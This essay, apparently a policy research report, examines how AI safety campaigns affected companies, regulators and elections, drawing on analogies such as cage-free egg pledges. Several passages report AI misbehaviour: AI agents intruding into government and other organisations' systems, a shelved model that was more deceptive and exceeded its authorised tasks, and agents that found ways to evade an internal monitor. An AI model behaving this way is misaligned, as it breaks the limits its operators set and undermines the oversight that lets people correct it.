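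The most useful White House records are briefing papers and calendars from 8 September to 4 October. They would show whether officials planned the meeting with AI companies before or after learning about the intrusions into federal sites, and whether anyone raised Coxon's posts. Interviews could help explain the officials' reasons, if researchers questioned staff separately and checked their answers against the documents. Data from X on who shared the thread in its first few hours would show whether campaigners helped it spread.

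Comparing countries would be another test. People in many countries could read Coxon's posts, but it was the Australian government's health website that an AI agent got into. If incidents matter most, Australia should have tightened its rules more than similar countries that had campaigns of about the same strength but no intrusion. The comparison would work better for security rules than for limits on training, because Australia has no frontier developer to regulate.

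## Do campaigns change what companies plan?

Campaigners who can't get a law passed often pressure companies directly. A chief executive can agree to a demand quickly, without a vote in parliament, but can break the agreement just as quickly. How often companies agree, and whether they keep their word, depends heavily on what the campaign asks for.

### Protests, boycotts and share prices

The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule measured how investors reacted to 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, all reported in the *New York Times*. They compared how each company's shares performed with what would be expected given the market as a whole. From 20 days before a protest to 5 days after it, the shares did about 1% worse than expected on average. The shortfall was larger for protests about workers or consumers, and for those that received longer articles. Neither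 the number of protesters nor a boycott made a significant difference.

The true effect is probably smaller than 1%. The loss fell to 0.4% when King and Soule left out protests that coincided with other major company news. Most of the period they studied came before each protest, so some of the loss may reflect whatever provoked the protest. Companies that newspapers already covered heavily lost less, so protests against the best-known AI developers may have a smaller effect.

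A lower share price gives executives a reason to listen, but it doesn't show that they changed anything, so King also studied concessions, using newspaper reports of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors?* (King, 2021) reports that about 25% of the boycotts that received national media attention won concessions. Boycotts were more likely to succeed if the company already had a damaged reputation and falling sales, according to civilresistance.info's summary of the research, *Brayden King*.

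Some of those companies might have changed anyway, and boycotts that never made the national news probably did worse. King has since wondered whether boycotts are becoming less effective because there are so many of them. He told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that companies might do better to "wait it out".

### What happened to the cage-free pledges

Corporate promises about farm animals are unusually well recorded because campaigners kept count of them. Most egg-laying hens live in cages. Advocates have asked supermarkets, restaurants and hotels to promise to buy only cage-free eggs by a set date, and most of the promises came in 2015 or later. Some groups negotiated politely, while others organised petitions and protests against companies that refused.

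The campaigns probably caused many of these promises. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review by a research group that supports animal advocates, describes evidence collected by Founders Pledge, which advises donors. Many large companies made their promises right after a campaign targeted them, some announced them jointly with campaigners, and companies stopped making new ones when campaigns stopped. This evidence is stronger than what exists for most campaigns, though it does not prove that the campaigns caused the promises.

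Companies kept most of the early promises. Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*, reported figures from the campaigners' own alliance for pledges due by 2024. Then more than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the total, fell due in 2025. By February 2026 companies had met only 64% of all pledges due by the end of 2025, according to Faunalytics. Suppose that as many pledges fell due in 2025 as in all earlier years together, and that companies had met 93% of the earlier ones. The share they had met among those due in 2025 would then be

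(2 × 64%) − 93% = 35%

Companies that chose the later date may have been less committed from the start. The figures also count companies rather than hens, so a small café chain gets the same weight as a global food manufacturer.

In the United States, the share of hens living outside cages rose from 6% in 2015 to 46%. Ten states also restricted cages or the sale of eggs from caged hens, so companies' pledges don't explain the whole increase. Mendez and Peacock (2022), in *The Impact of Corporate Social Responsibility on Animal Welfare Standards*, tried to separate the effects of pledges and laws using data from 44 countries over 13 years. After they adjusted for legislation and bird flu, each additional pledge in a country was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens in cage-free housing. A hundred more pledges would correspond to a rise of about 3.5 points,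 or between 1 and 6 points given the uncertainty range that Rethink Priorities published. Mendez and Peacock tested for several kinds of bias, but changing attitudes to animals could still have led to both the pledges and the new housing.

Campaign groups do most of the monitoring. They read companies' reports, ask suppliers for confirmation, sometimes use outside audits, and publish the results. Shoppers could not easily do this themselves. In one survey that Faunalytics cites, 56% of egg buyers did not know whether their grocery stores had made a cage-free promise. But in another, 46% of an American grocer's customers said they would probably or definitely shop elsewhere if it broke one.

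Even with monitoring, some companies have missed, delayed or decided to drop their cage-free pledges. The American supermarket chain Kroger missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Unilever uses only cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7%, and it has said it will end its worldwide commitment. Sodexo has extended some deadlines to 2035, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release. Head offices also promise things they do not fully control. Faunalytics' *Cage-Free Hotel Pledges Mean Little Without Strong Regulation* reports that franchised hotels lag 20 to 50 percentage points behind hotels the same brands manage themselves.

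The same movement has had far less success with a broader demand. Companies that sign the Better Chicken Commitment promise to meet five standards for chickens raised for meat, including more space, slower-growing breeds and outside verification. By February 2026 they had met only 6% of the pledges due by the end of 2025, and 76% of the companies had not publicly reported any progress.

Higher production costs don't fully explain the difference. Faunalytics estimates the extra cost at 8% to 19% for cage-free eggs in the United States and 6% to 22% for the chicken standards worldwide. But a fried chicken restaurant spends much more on chicken than on eggs, and its chicken suppliers have to change several things at once. The chicken campaign is also newer. Still, a cage-free pledge is simpler to state, and anyone who visits the farm can see whether it is being kept.

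### Would the same approach work on an AI company?

A campaigner who left The Humane League, one of the main groups behind the egg pledges, to explore similar work on AI thinks that most companies make a simple comparison. They give in if

expected cost of resisting ≥ cost of giving in

Suppose a restaurant chain spends $10 million a year on eggs. If cage-free eggs cost 15% more, giving in to a cage-free campaign would cost $1.5 million. If executives see a 20% chance that resisting would lose them $10 million in sales, the expected cost of resisting is 0.20 × $10 million = $2 million, so they give in.

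Now take an AI company that would lose $3 billion by delaying a model for three months. With the same 20% chance of damage, the campaign would have to threaten a loss of

$3 billion ÷ 0.20 = $15 billion

The campaigner worried that the cost of falling behind in AI might have no upper limit, whereas a food company knows roughly what eggs will cost. The campaigner also worried that AI campaigners did not yet have precise demands. A company will readily promise to take safety seriously, because nobody can show that it has broken such a promise.

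Common demands on AI companies differ a great deal on these points:

| Demand | Is it concrete? | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Let outsiders test models before release | Only if it names the testers and their access | Yes, if the testers can publish | Low to moderate |
| Reserve a fixed share of computing power for safety research | Yes | Not without internal records | High |
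| Stop training if rivals also stop | Partly | Only with inspections | Possibly enormous |

If AI companies behave like food companies, the first demand should be the easiest to win and the last the hardest. But a company can meet the first demand by publishing a document that requires very little, which was also the weakness of the early animal welfare policies.

### Quantum computers and the gap between worry and planning

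A company can also fully accept a warning and still do little about it. Researchers have known since the 1990s that a powerful enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. The US standards agency published replacement methods in August 2024. Companies have reason to hurry because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it once such a computer exists.

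Several surveys compare concern with preparation. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 2,600 of them in 2025. The security company Entrust sponsored a survey of 4,149 specialists, published as *2026 Global State of Post-Quantum and Cryptographic Security Trends* (2026). The consultancy Bain published its results in *Execs Aren’t Prepared for the Post-Quantum Cybersecurity Risks They Know Are Coming* (2026). DigiCert (2026), which sells the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity, surveyed 1,001 decision-makers.

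| Survey | Concern | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| ISACA, 2025 | 62% worry that quantum computers will break internet encryption | 5% have a defined quantum strategy |
| Entrust, January 2026 | 75% expect this within ten years | 38% are preparing |
| Bain, February 2026 | 70% expect it within five years | 9% have a roadmap |
| DigiCert, May 2026 | 85% expect it within ten years | 45% have a transition plan, and 7% have upgraded most of their certificates |

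The questions and the people surveyed differ too much for these figures to show a trend. The sponsors also sell products, advice or training, so they benefit if readers feel unprepared. But the gap appears in every survey. Even companies with a plan may not have a budget for it. Among Entrust's respondents, the share who named a lack of money as an obstacle rose from 31% to 39% in a year.

More warnings would probably achieve little. In *87% of Organizations Are Pursuing PQC. Only 7% Have Deployed It*, security consultant Ivezic (2026) examines the reasons DigiCert's respondents gave for delaying post-quantum cryptography (PQC). Old and complicated computer systems were the most common reason, given by 26%. Only 8% blamed a lack of executive support, and 3% did not know where to start. Complicated systems were also the most common obstacle in a survey of German and American organisations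 reported by SecurityBrief US.

Official deadlines have not yet worked much better. By 2025 American, British and European authorities had all published target dates, mostly between 2030 and 2035. Yet the share of organisations preparing fell from 41% to 38% in Entrust's next survey, and from 48% to 40% in the United States. Most of these dates were guidance that private companies could ignore without penalty.

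A stricter test began in June 2026, after DigiCert had finished its survey. An American executive order set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for federal systems and told officials to impose requirements on government contractors. In October, *State of Crypto Agility 2026* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that 38% of organisations in another survey had fully assessed their exposure to quantum computers, compared with 14% a year earlier. The two years' samples were different, so the higher figure could reflect an early effect of the order or no real change.

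According to DigiCert, the share of organisations with mostly quantum-safe certificates rose by about two percentage points in a year, to 7%. At that pace, it would reach only 15% in four more years, by 2030.

Progress was much faster where a few companies could make the change for everyone. Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of web traffic, announced in October 2025 that more than half of the human traffic it handled used quantum-safe encryption. Browser makers and Cloudflare had turned the encryption on by default, and most users never noticed. AI campaigners also need to persuade only a few companies, but those companies might have to give up revenue, which browser makers did not.

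### Google's employees and the Pentagon

Google employees ran the best-known campaign against an AI company's plans. In 2018 about 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Days later, it published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

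The demand resembled the cage-free one. It concerned a single contract with an end date, reportedly worth at least $9 million, which is very little for Google. Internal emails suggested that the work might grow to $250 million a year, so ending it could have cost Google more. But Google also needed AI researchers, who could easily find jobs elsewhere. The timing and the staff's bargaining power make it very likely that the protest ended the contract. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other suppliers.

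In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis and a colleague justified the change by pointing to global competition over AI and arguing that democracies should lead. By then, military work was worth more and employees had less influence. In 2024, Google had dismissed about 50 people after protests against its contract with the Israeli government. In 2018, employees had ended a contract, but they had no way to enforce the broader pledge once management wanted to change it.

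### How well did AI companies keep their promises?

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more companies joined later. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, protect the models' weights from theft and find ways to label AI-generated content. Jennifer Wang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues later scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

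These scores may underestimate what companies did, especially on security. A company can protect its weights well without telling anyone how, and it would then get no credit. However, a promise that outsiders can't check is of little use to campaigners, even if the company keeps it. The scores also don't show what the White House changed, because some companies were testing their models before they promised to.

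At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and the number of signatories later reached 20. Twelve of the 20 (60%) had done so by late 2025, close to the overall fulfillment rate for the cage-free pledges. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8% and 35%. They did not assess whether the companies followed their frameworks. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has legally required the largest developers to publish such frameworks.

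Campaigners have used these promises to embarrass companies. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report until weeks later. PauseAI then persuaded 60 British politicians to sign a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting the commitments. It could argue this because they did not specify exactly what companies had to publish or when.

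Promises about spending have been even harder to enforce. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to controlling superintelligence. The following May, *Fortune* reported that the team responsible, which OpenAI had by then disbanded, had never received anything close to that amount. People outside the company could not check whether OpenAI was keeping the promise until former staff talked to journalists.

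### OpenAI's restructuring

Campaigners had more success when regulators could block a company's plans. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which later created a company to raise money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene because they protect charitable assets. More than 60 Californian nonprofit and community groups urged the state's attorney general to act, and former OpenAI employees joined legal scholars and scientists in an open letter against the plan.

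In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. Under a revised restructuring completed that October, the nonprofit received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' profits in decisions about safety and security. The company must also notify the attorneys general before major changes.

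The campaigners did not get everything they wanted. The old limits on investors' profits disappeared, and the boards of the nonprofit and the company had nearly the same members. The campaign supplied legal arguments and made it harder to approve the plan quietly, but it did not start the review. Both attorneys general were already looking into the plan in late 2024, and Elon Musk was suing to stop it.

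OpenAI compromised because keeping the nonprofit in control would hurt it much less than failing to get the attorneys general's approval. Investors had made billions of dollars conditional on the restructuring, so the attorneys general could do serious damage just by withholding that approval. The terms are also more secure than a company's own pledge, because OpenAI made these commitments to officials who can take it to court.

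### The promise Anthropic dropped

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Unlike most company policies, the promise restricted training itself, and keeping it could have been extremely expensive. *TIME* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the promise.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody. In the new policy, Anthropic promises to report regularly on risk and to keep its safety measures at least as good as those of competitors. It would consider a delay if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

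Anthropic's argument is serious, and a company that admits it won't stop alone is at least being honest. But the promise was valuable only for the moment when it became hard to keep. Other companies may also doubt any future offer to stop together if the developer best known for caution has abandoned its own commitment. OpenAI had already said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar safeguards.

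Campaigners could criticise the decision but not prevent it, because Anthropic had written the promise itself and no regulator or contract required the company to keep it.

### Why did companies change course in autumn 2026?

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short in tests of alignment (how reliably a model does what people intend). According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

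OpenAI changed a release date, which is a bigger sacrifice than publishing a policy. But it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model. No public evidence shows that OpenAI trained its next models more slowly or moved money from building them to safety research.

The test results are the most direct explanation, and a believable one, because OpenAI had little to gain from inventing an embarrassing fault. But somebody still had to decide which results were too bad to accept. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, so another model that exceeded its instructions would have damaged the company's reputation much more than a year earlier. Lawmakers were also writing bills that would let the government block dangerous models, and a bad release could have strengthened the case for those bills.

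Legal penalties were probably a minor consideration, because the fines in SB 53 are tiny compared with the revenue from a leading model. A lawsuit from someone harmed by the model could cost a company far more than the fines.

Public pressure probably affected OpenAI's decision only indirectly, if at all. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic less than three weeks before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, and his warning was still prominent. But campaigners were asking for laws and a ban on superintelligence, not a delay to this model. If OpenAI's records show that the tests had failed and managers had decided before 8 September, Coxon can't have influenced the decision.

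Expected regulation better explains what companies did about outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic said it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

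Both announcements came after the White House had set a deadline at the end of December for hiring auditors, and while Congress was considering bills that would require outside evaluation. The companies therefore had good reason to set up arrangements they liked before the government imposed others. Campaigners deserve some credit, because they had demanded outside audits since 2023 and helped keep them in the bills. But agreements this detailed can take months to negotiate, so the companies may have started before the White House set the deadline.

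Giving outside researchers access has already changed how one company monitors its AI. In a three-week test of the system that OpenAI used to watch its internal AI agents, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This was a specific fault that the company could fix without delaying a product for long.

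Staff opinion is the hardest cause to assess. Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with much of Coxon's warning, and a company that competes for researchers has to take such views seriously. Google's employees showed in 2018 that staff can end a project. But no company has said that its employees forced any of the decisions of autumn 2026, and executives who shared their employees' concerns might have made the same decisions without pressure.

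Campaigners still can't tell whether AI companies have changed their safety spending or training plans, because companies rarely publish either. METR's staff inside Anthropic may be able to find out. If they report the figures, campaigners could ask for a specific share of computing power to go to safety and check whether the company delivers it, much as campaigners do with cage-free egg pledges.

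## Can campaigns backfire or provoke stronger opposition?

Critics say that campaigns about AI have sometimes backfired by encouraging people to build the technology, provoking the industry into spending on elections, making safety a partisan issue, distracting officials from harms AI already causes, and pushing a few followers towards violence. If any of this is true, a campaign could leave governments and companies planning less carefully than they would have without it.

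### Did warnings help start the race?

A warning that AI could outthink humanity also implies that whoever controls it might become enormously powerful, and some listeners will take that as a reason to build it first.

In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about artificial general intelligence, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in the subject, helped DeepMind raise money and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

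The history partly supports this. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference organised by Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who began to worry about AI after reading Yudkowsky, also invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million. In May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. They announced OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because of disagreements over safety (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

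Altman's email is good evidence of his motives, because he wrote it privately and before OpenAI existed, but it is much weaker evidence that AI would have developed more slowly without the warnings. The breakthrough that drew large companies into the field came in 2012 from a university group in Toronto working on image recognition. Google and Facebook were soon competing to hire such researchers. Without Yudkowsky, DeepMind might have struggled to raise money and OpenAI might not exist, but some other company would probably have trained large language models a little later.

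The same logic now supports racing to build AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner cited the power of superintelligence to argue for a national project to build it, and Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who care about safety should be among the leaders. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects objections to that position. The Vox journalist Sigal Samuel compared it to Russian roulette, and the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought Anthropic or OpenAI should stop unilaterally, even though the pause could not last long.

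Campaigners can reply that people race to build superintelligence only when they hear that it will be powerful but not that nobody can control it. If nobody can control it, the winner gains nothing by building it first. But governments have long experience of controlling powerful technologies, so the claim that AI will be powerful is easier to believe than the claim that it can't be controlled. Campaigners who stress what AI will be able to do, and leave control until later, therefore run a greater risk of encouraging others to join the race.

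### The money that followed

Companies that face costly rules have a reason to organise against them. Technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two new super PACs on 26 August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate struck out the ban on state AI laws, according to Woolf. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to a candidate's campaign.

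One of the committees was Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, then created a rival network, Public First, to elect supporters of stronger rules. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million, as Urwin reported in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, and later doubled the total. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave some of its money on the condition that it not be spent on elections.

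Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's lobbying for AI laws and might not have existed without it. He represents companies that dislike such laws, so he has a reason to blame the laws' supporters. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that AI donors followed the example of cryptocurrency companies, which had spent heavily on the 2024 elections to avoid regulation. With so much money at stake, AI companies would probably have entered politics eventually, but campaigners gave them a reason to do it in 2025.

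Groups that want tighter AI rules ended up spending more on candidates than industry super PACs did, $44.4 million compared with $27.9 million, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. Those groups include critics of Big Tech as well as safety advocates. Another tracker puts the combined total at $79 million across 68 seats. Neither count is complete. By late September, AI companies and their leaders had given more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center.

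### Alex Bores and the midterms

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main target. He had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Sledge found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on him, most of it in support. That was 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Rogelberg, who also counts allied groups, puts the totals at $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him.

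Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35% with most of the votes counted (Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026)). But Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them. He was also the favourite and had $10 million of help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so it is hard to credit Leading the Future with his victory.

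Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 1047, thinks Leading the Future's attacks helped Bores. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), he says that Bores was polling in single digits before the group got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. He may be right, but Bores's allies spent even more on him in the same months, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

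After the primaries, the industry became cautious. When Sledge wrote in late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The results below are from the morning after the vote, as reported in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

| Race | Candidate | Supporter | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and an allied group | $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
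| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First | $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First | $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Graham's opponent turned the spending against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". The Democrats that Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI laws, but most of the Republicans it backed lost. Two groups that attacked candidates for their links to the AI industry had the best record, as all eleven of their targets lost. Gage warns, however, that most of those targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Candidates' party explains most of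 these results at least as well as AI money does.

Super PACs can also make their records look better by supporting candidates who were going to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how this worked for Fairshake, the largest cryptocurrency network. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate was therefore

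(74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) ≈ 91%

although it did little better than a coin toss where money could have mattered. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general election spending into safe seats, as Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports.

Voters' own accounts do not clearly show how much AI influenced their votes. In one poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more people cited other factors, such as corruption and the cost of living. Polls usually find more concern about an issue when they ask about it directly than when voters name their own priorities. When the *New York Times* and Siena asked voters to name their most important issue, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres.

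The campaigns provoked expensive opposition, but in 2026 that opposition won very little. Altman himself said in October that AI money in politics was not working. A super PAC can still succeed without winning races if legislators avoid the subject for fear of becoming its next target. Kovacevich thinks both networks were partly trying to warn legislators in this way. Election results don't show which bills legislators were too afraid to write, so they probably understate the effect. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is looking ahead to 2028.

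### Will AI become a partisan issue?

When a party takes up an issue, it gives its opponents a reason to reject it. This would hurt AI campaigners even after the Democrats' victory. They would still need Republican support, because President Trump can veto bills and most laws need 60 votes in the Senate.

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 American state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Of those who replied, 65% wanted to start regulating AI now rather than wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between AI's benefits for innovation and its ethical risks, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans considered the risks a major concern.

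Democrats and Republicans disagreed about what to do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Support for giving government more AI expertise was about 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

Jacobson and colleagues then followed debates over AI laws that three states had passed. They looked for four things that might make the issue partisan: how supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for it, and which existing area of politics it falls into.

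- In **Idaho** in 2019, a Republican's bill would have required proof that software used to assess defendants before trial was free of racial bias. When colleagues disputed that bias was a problem, he dropped the requirement and kept a rule opening the software to public inspection. It passed unanimously.
- **Illinois** won support from both parties in 2019 for a law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans opposed an amendment that required companies to report applicants' race, though it carried no penalties.
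- **Colorado** split along party lines in 2021 over discrimination by insurers' algorithms, after insurance associations lined up against civil rights and consumer groups. In 2022 six academics supported limits on facial recognition, and some Republicans who had fought the insurance bill voted for them.

The pattern suggests that politicians cooperate more easily on problems that seem new, such as software nobody can inspect, than on those that revive an old dispute, such as racial discrimination. Academics may also help because neither party sees them as opponents. But the two Colorado bills differed in much more than their witnesses, and four debates are too few to show which difference mattered. Only about 2% of the legislators answered the survey, a year before ChatGPT came out.

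The study is both encouraging and worrying for safety campaigners. Neither party has an established position on losing control of AI, so campaigners can present it as a new problem. But they want binding rules, which the parties disagreed about in the survey even though they agreed on AI's risks. Jacobson and colleagues also found that cooperation became harder as lobbying became better organised, and the super PACs have since organised it on a much larger scale.

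The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race in June after refusing to drop an AI transparency bill that the White House opposed. A super PAC allied with Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres. After the election, Trump's former press secretary urged Republicans to win the issue back by writing Trump's accord with AI companies into law (Spicer 2026, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*).

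Democrats have nevertheless begun to treat AI as their own issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran advertisements about AI or holding technology companies to account. It found only two advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech. Tech Oversight campaigns against the large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep running these advertisements, so it has an interest in making the message look successful. If Democrats continue, Republicans may see AI rules as an attack on their party and its donors. Public First tried to prevent this by supporting candidates from both parties, but most of the Republicans it supported lost, leaving it with fewer allies in that party.

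Campaigners are only one cause. Trump's closeness to technology executives gave Democrats an obvious target. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres. That anger began with residents rather than safety groups.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out present harms?

Some researchers and civil rights groups share the AI Now Institute's view that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

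In three preregistered survey experiments, a total of 10,800 participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were still much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

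With a sample this large, Hoes and Gilardi would probably have noticed any substantial distraction among the public. But reading a few headlines is different from following years of news coverage. People answering a survey can also worry about every risk at once, while a minister with an hour for AI or an institute with a fixed number of staff has to choose which risks to work on.

Critics can still reasonably object that campaigns about speculative risks draw officials' attention away from present harms. Before the Bletchley summit in 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human rights groups, complained in an open letter that Rishi Sunak had left out the people AI was already affecting and concentrated on speculative risks. Britain's AI Security Institute later stopped working on bias while its budget grew. That looks like crowding out, although safety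 campaigners had not asked for the change, and the government made it when American politics had turned against work on bias.

American election campaigns provide some evidence against the objection that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Tech Oversight found that the most common themes in Democratic advertisements were living costs and political corruption, while others concerned children or health insurers' use of AI. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of extinction, but Hashim and colleagues mention it as a surprise. After years of such warnings, candidates evidently still talked about present concerns such as electricity bills. Researchers could test the effect on officials more directly by comparing how committees divide their hearings, and how agencies divide their staff, between present and future harms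 before and after a major warning.

### What happens when a prediction misses its date?

People may stop listening to someone whose warnings do not come true. The best measurements come from weather forecasting. In a 2009 study of American tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher.

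Forecasts about AI are harder to check than tornado warnings, which expire within the hour, but opponents still cite apparent misses. In August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because leading models were reaching similar levels and none had pulled ahead by improving itself. That November, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own estimate as around 2030.

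The damage does not seem to have lasted, because the administration changed course over Mythos only eight months after Sacks's post. Earlier forecasts did not appear to matter much either way. But this is a single case, and a campaign that kept predicting specific years might lose its audience for longer. Forecasters can limit the risk by publishing a range of dates and saying in advance what would change their minds.

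### Violence and the radical wing

Alarm can also lead people to believe violence is justified. Someone who is certain that a company will soon kill everyone may think almost any action against it is self-defence.

In November 2025, a threat led OpenAI to lock down its offices. Stop AI said the man involved had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and that it had reported him to the police and warned OpenAI. In April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. The man police arrested had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI and many others in the movement condemned the attack.

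These cases show that the danger is real, but they don't show how much campaigns add to it. Almost everyone who reads a warning about extinction stays peaceful, and a violent person might have found another cause. The movement's best protection is probably to act on a member's threats before anyone outside the group is hurt, as Stop AI did. Leaders make this harder when they call executives murderers or say that only days remain.

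Radicals could still help moderates by making them look reasonable, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), with 2,772 participants in two online experiments about animal rights and climate change. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. If the result applies to AI, a group that peacefully demands a permanent ban would not make supporters of testing look more moderate.

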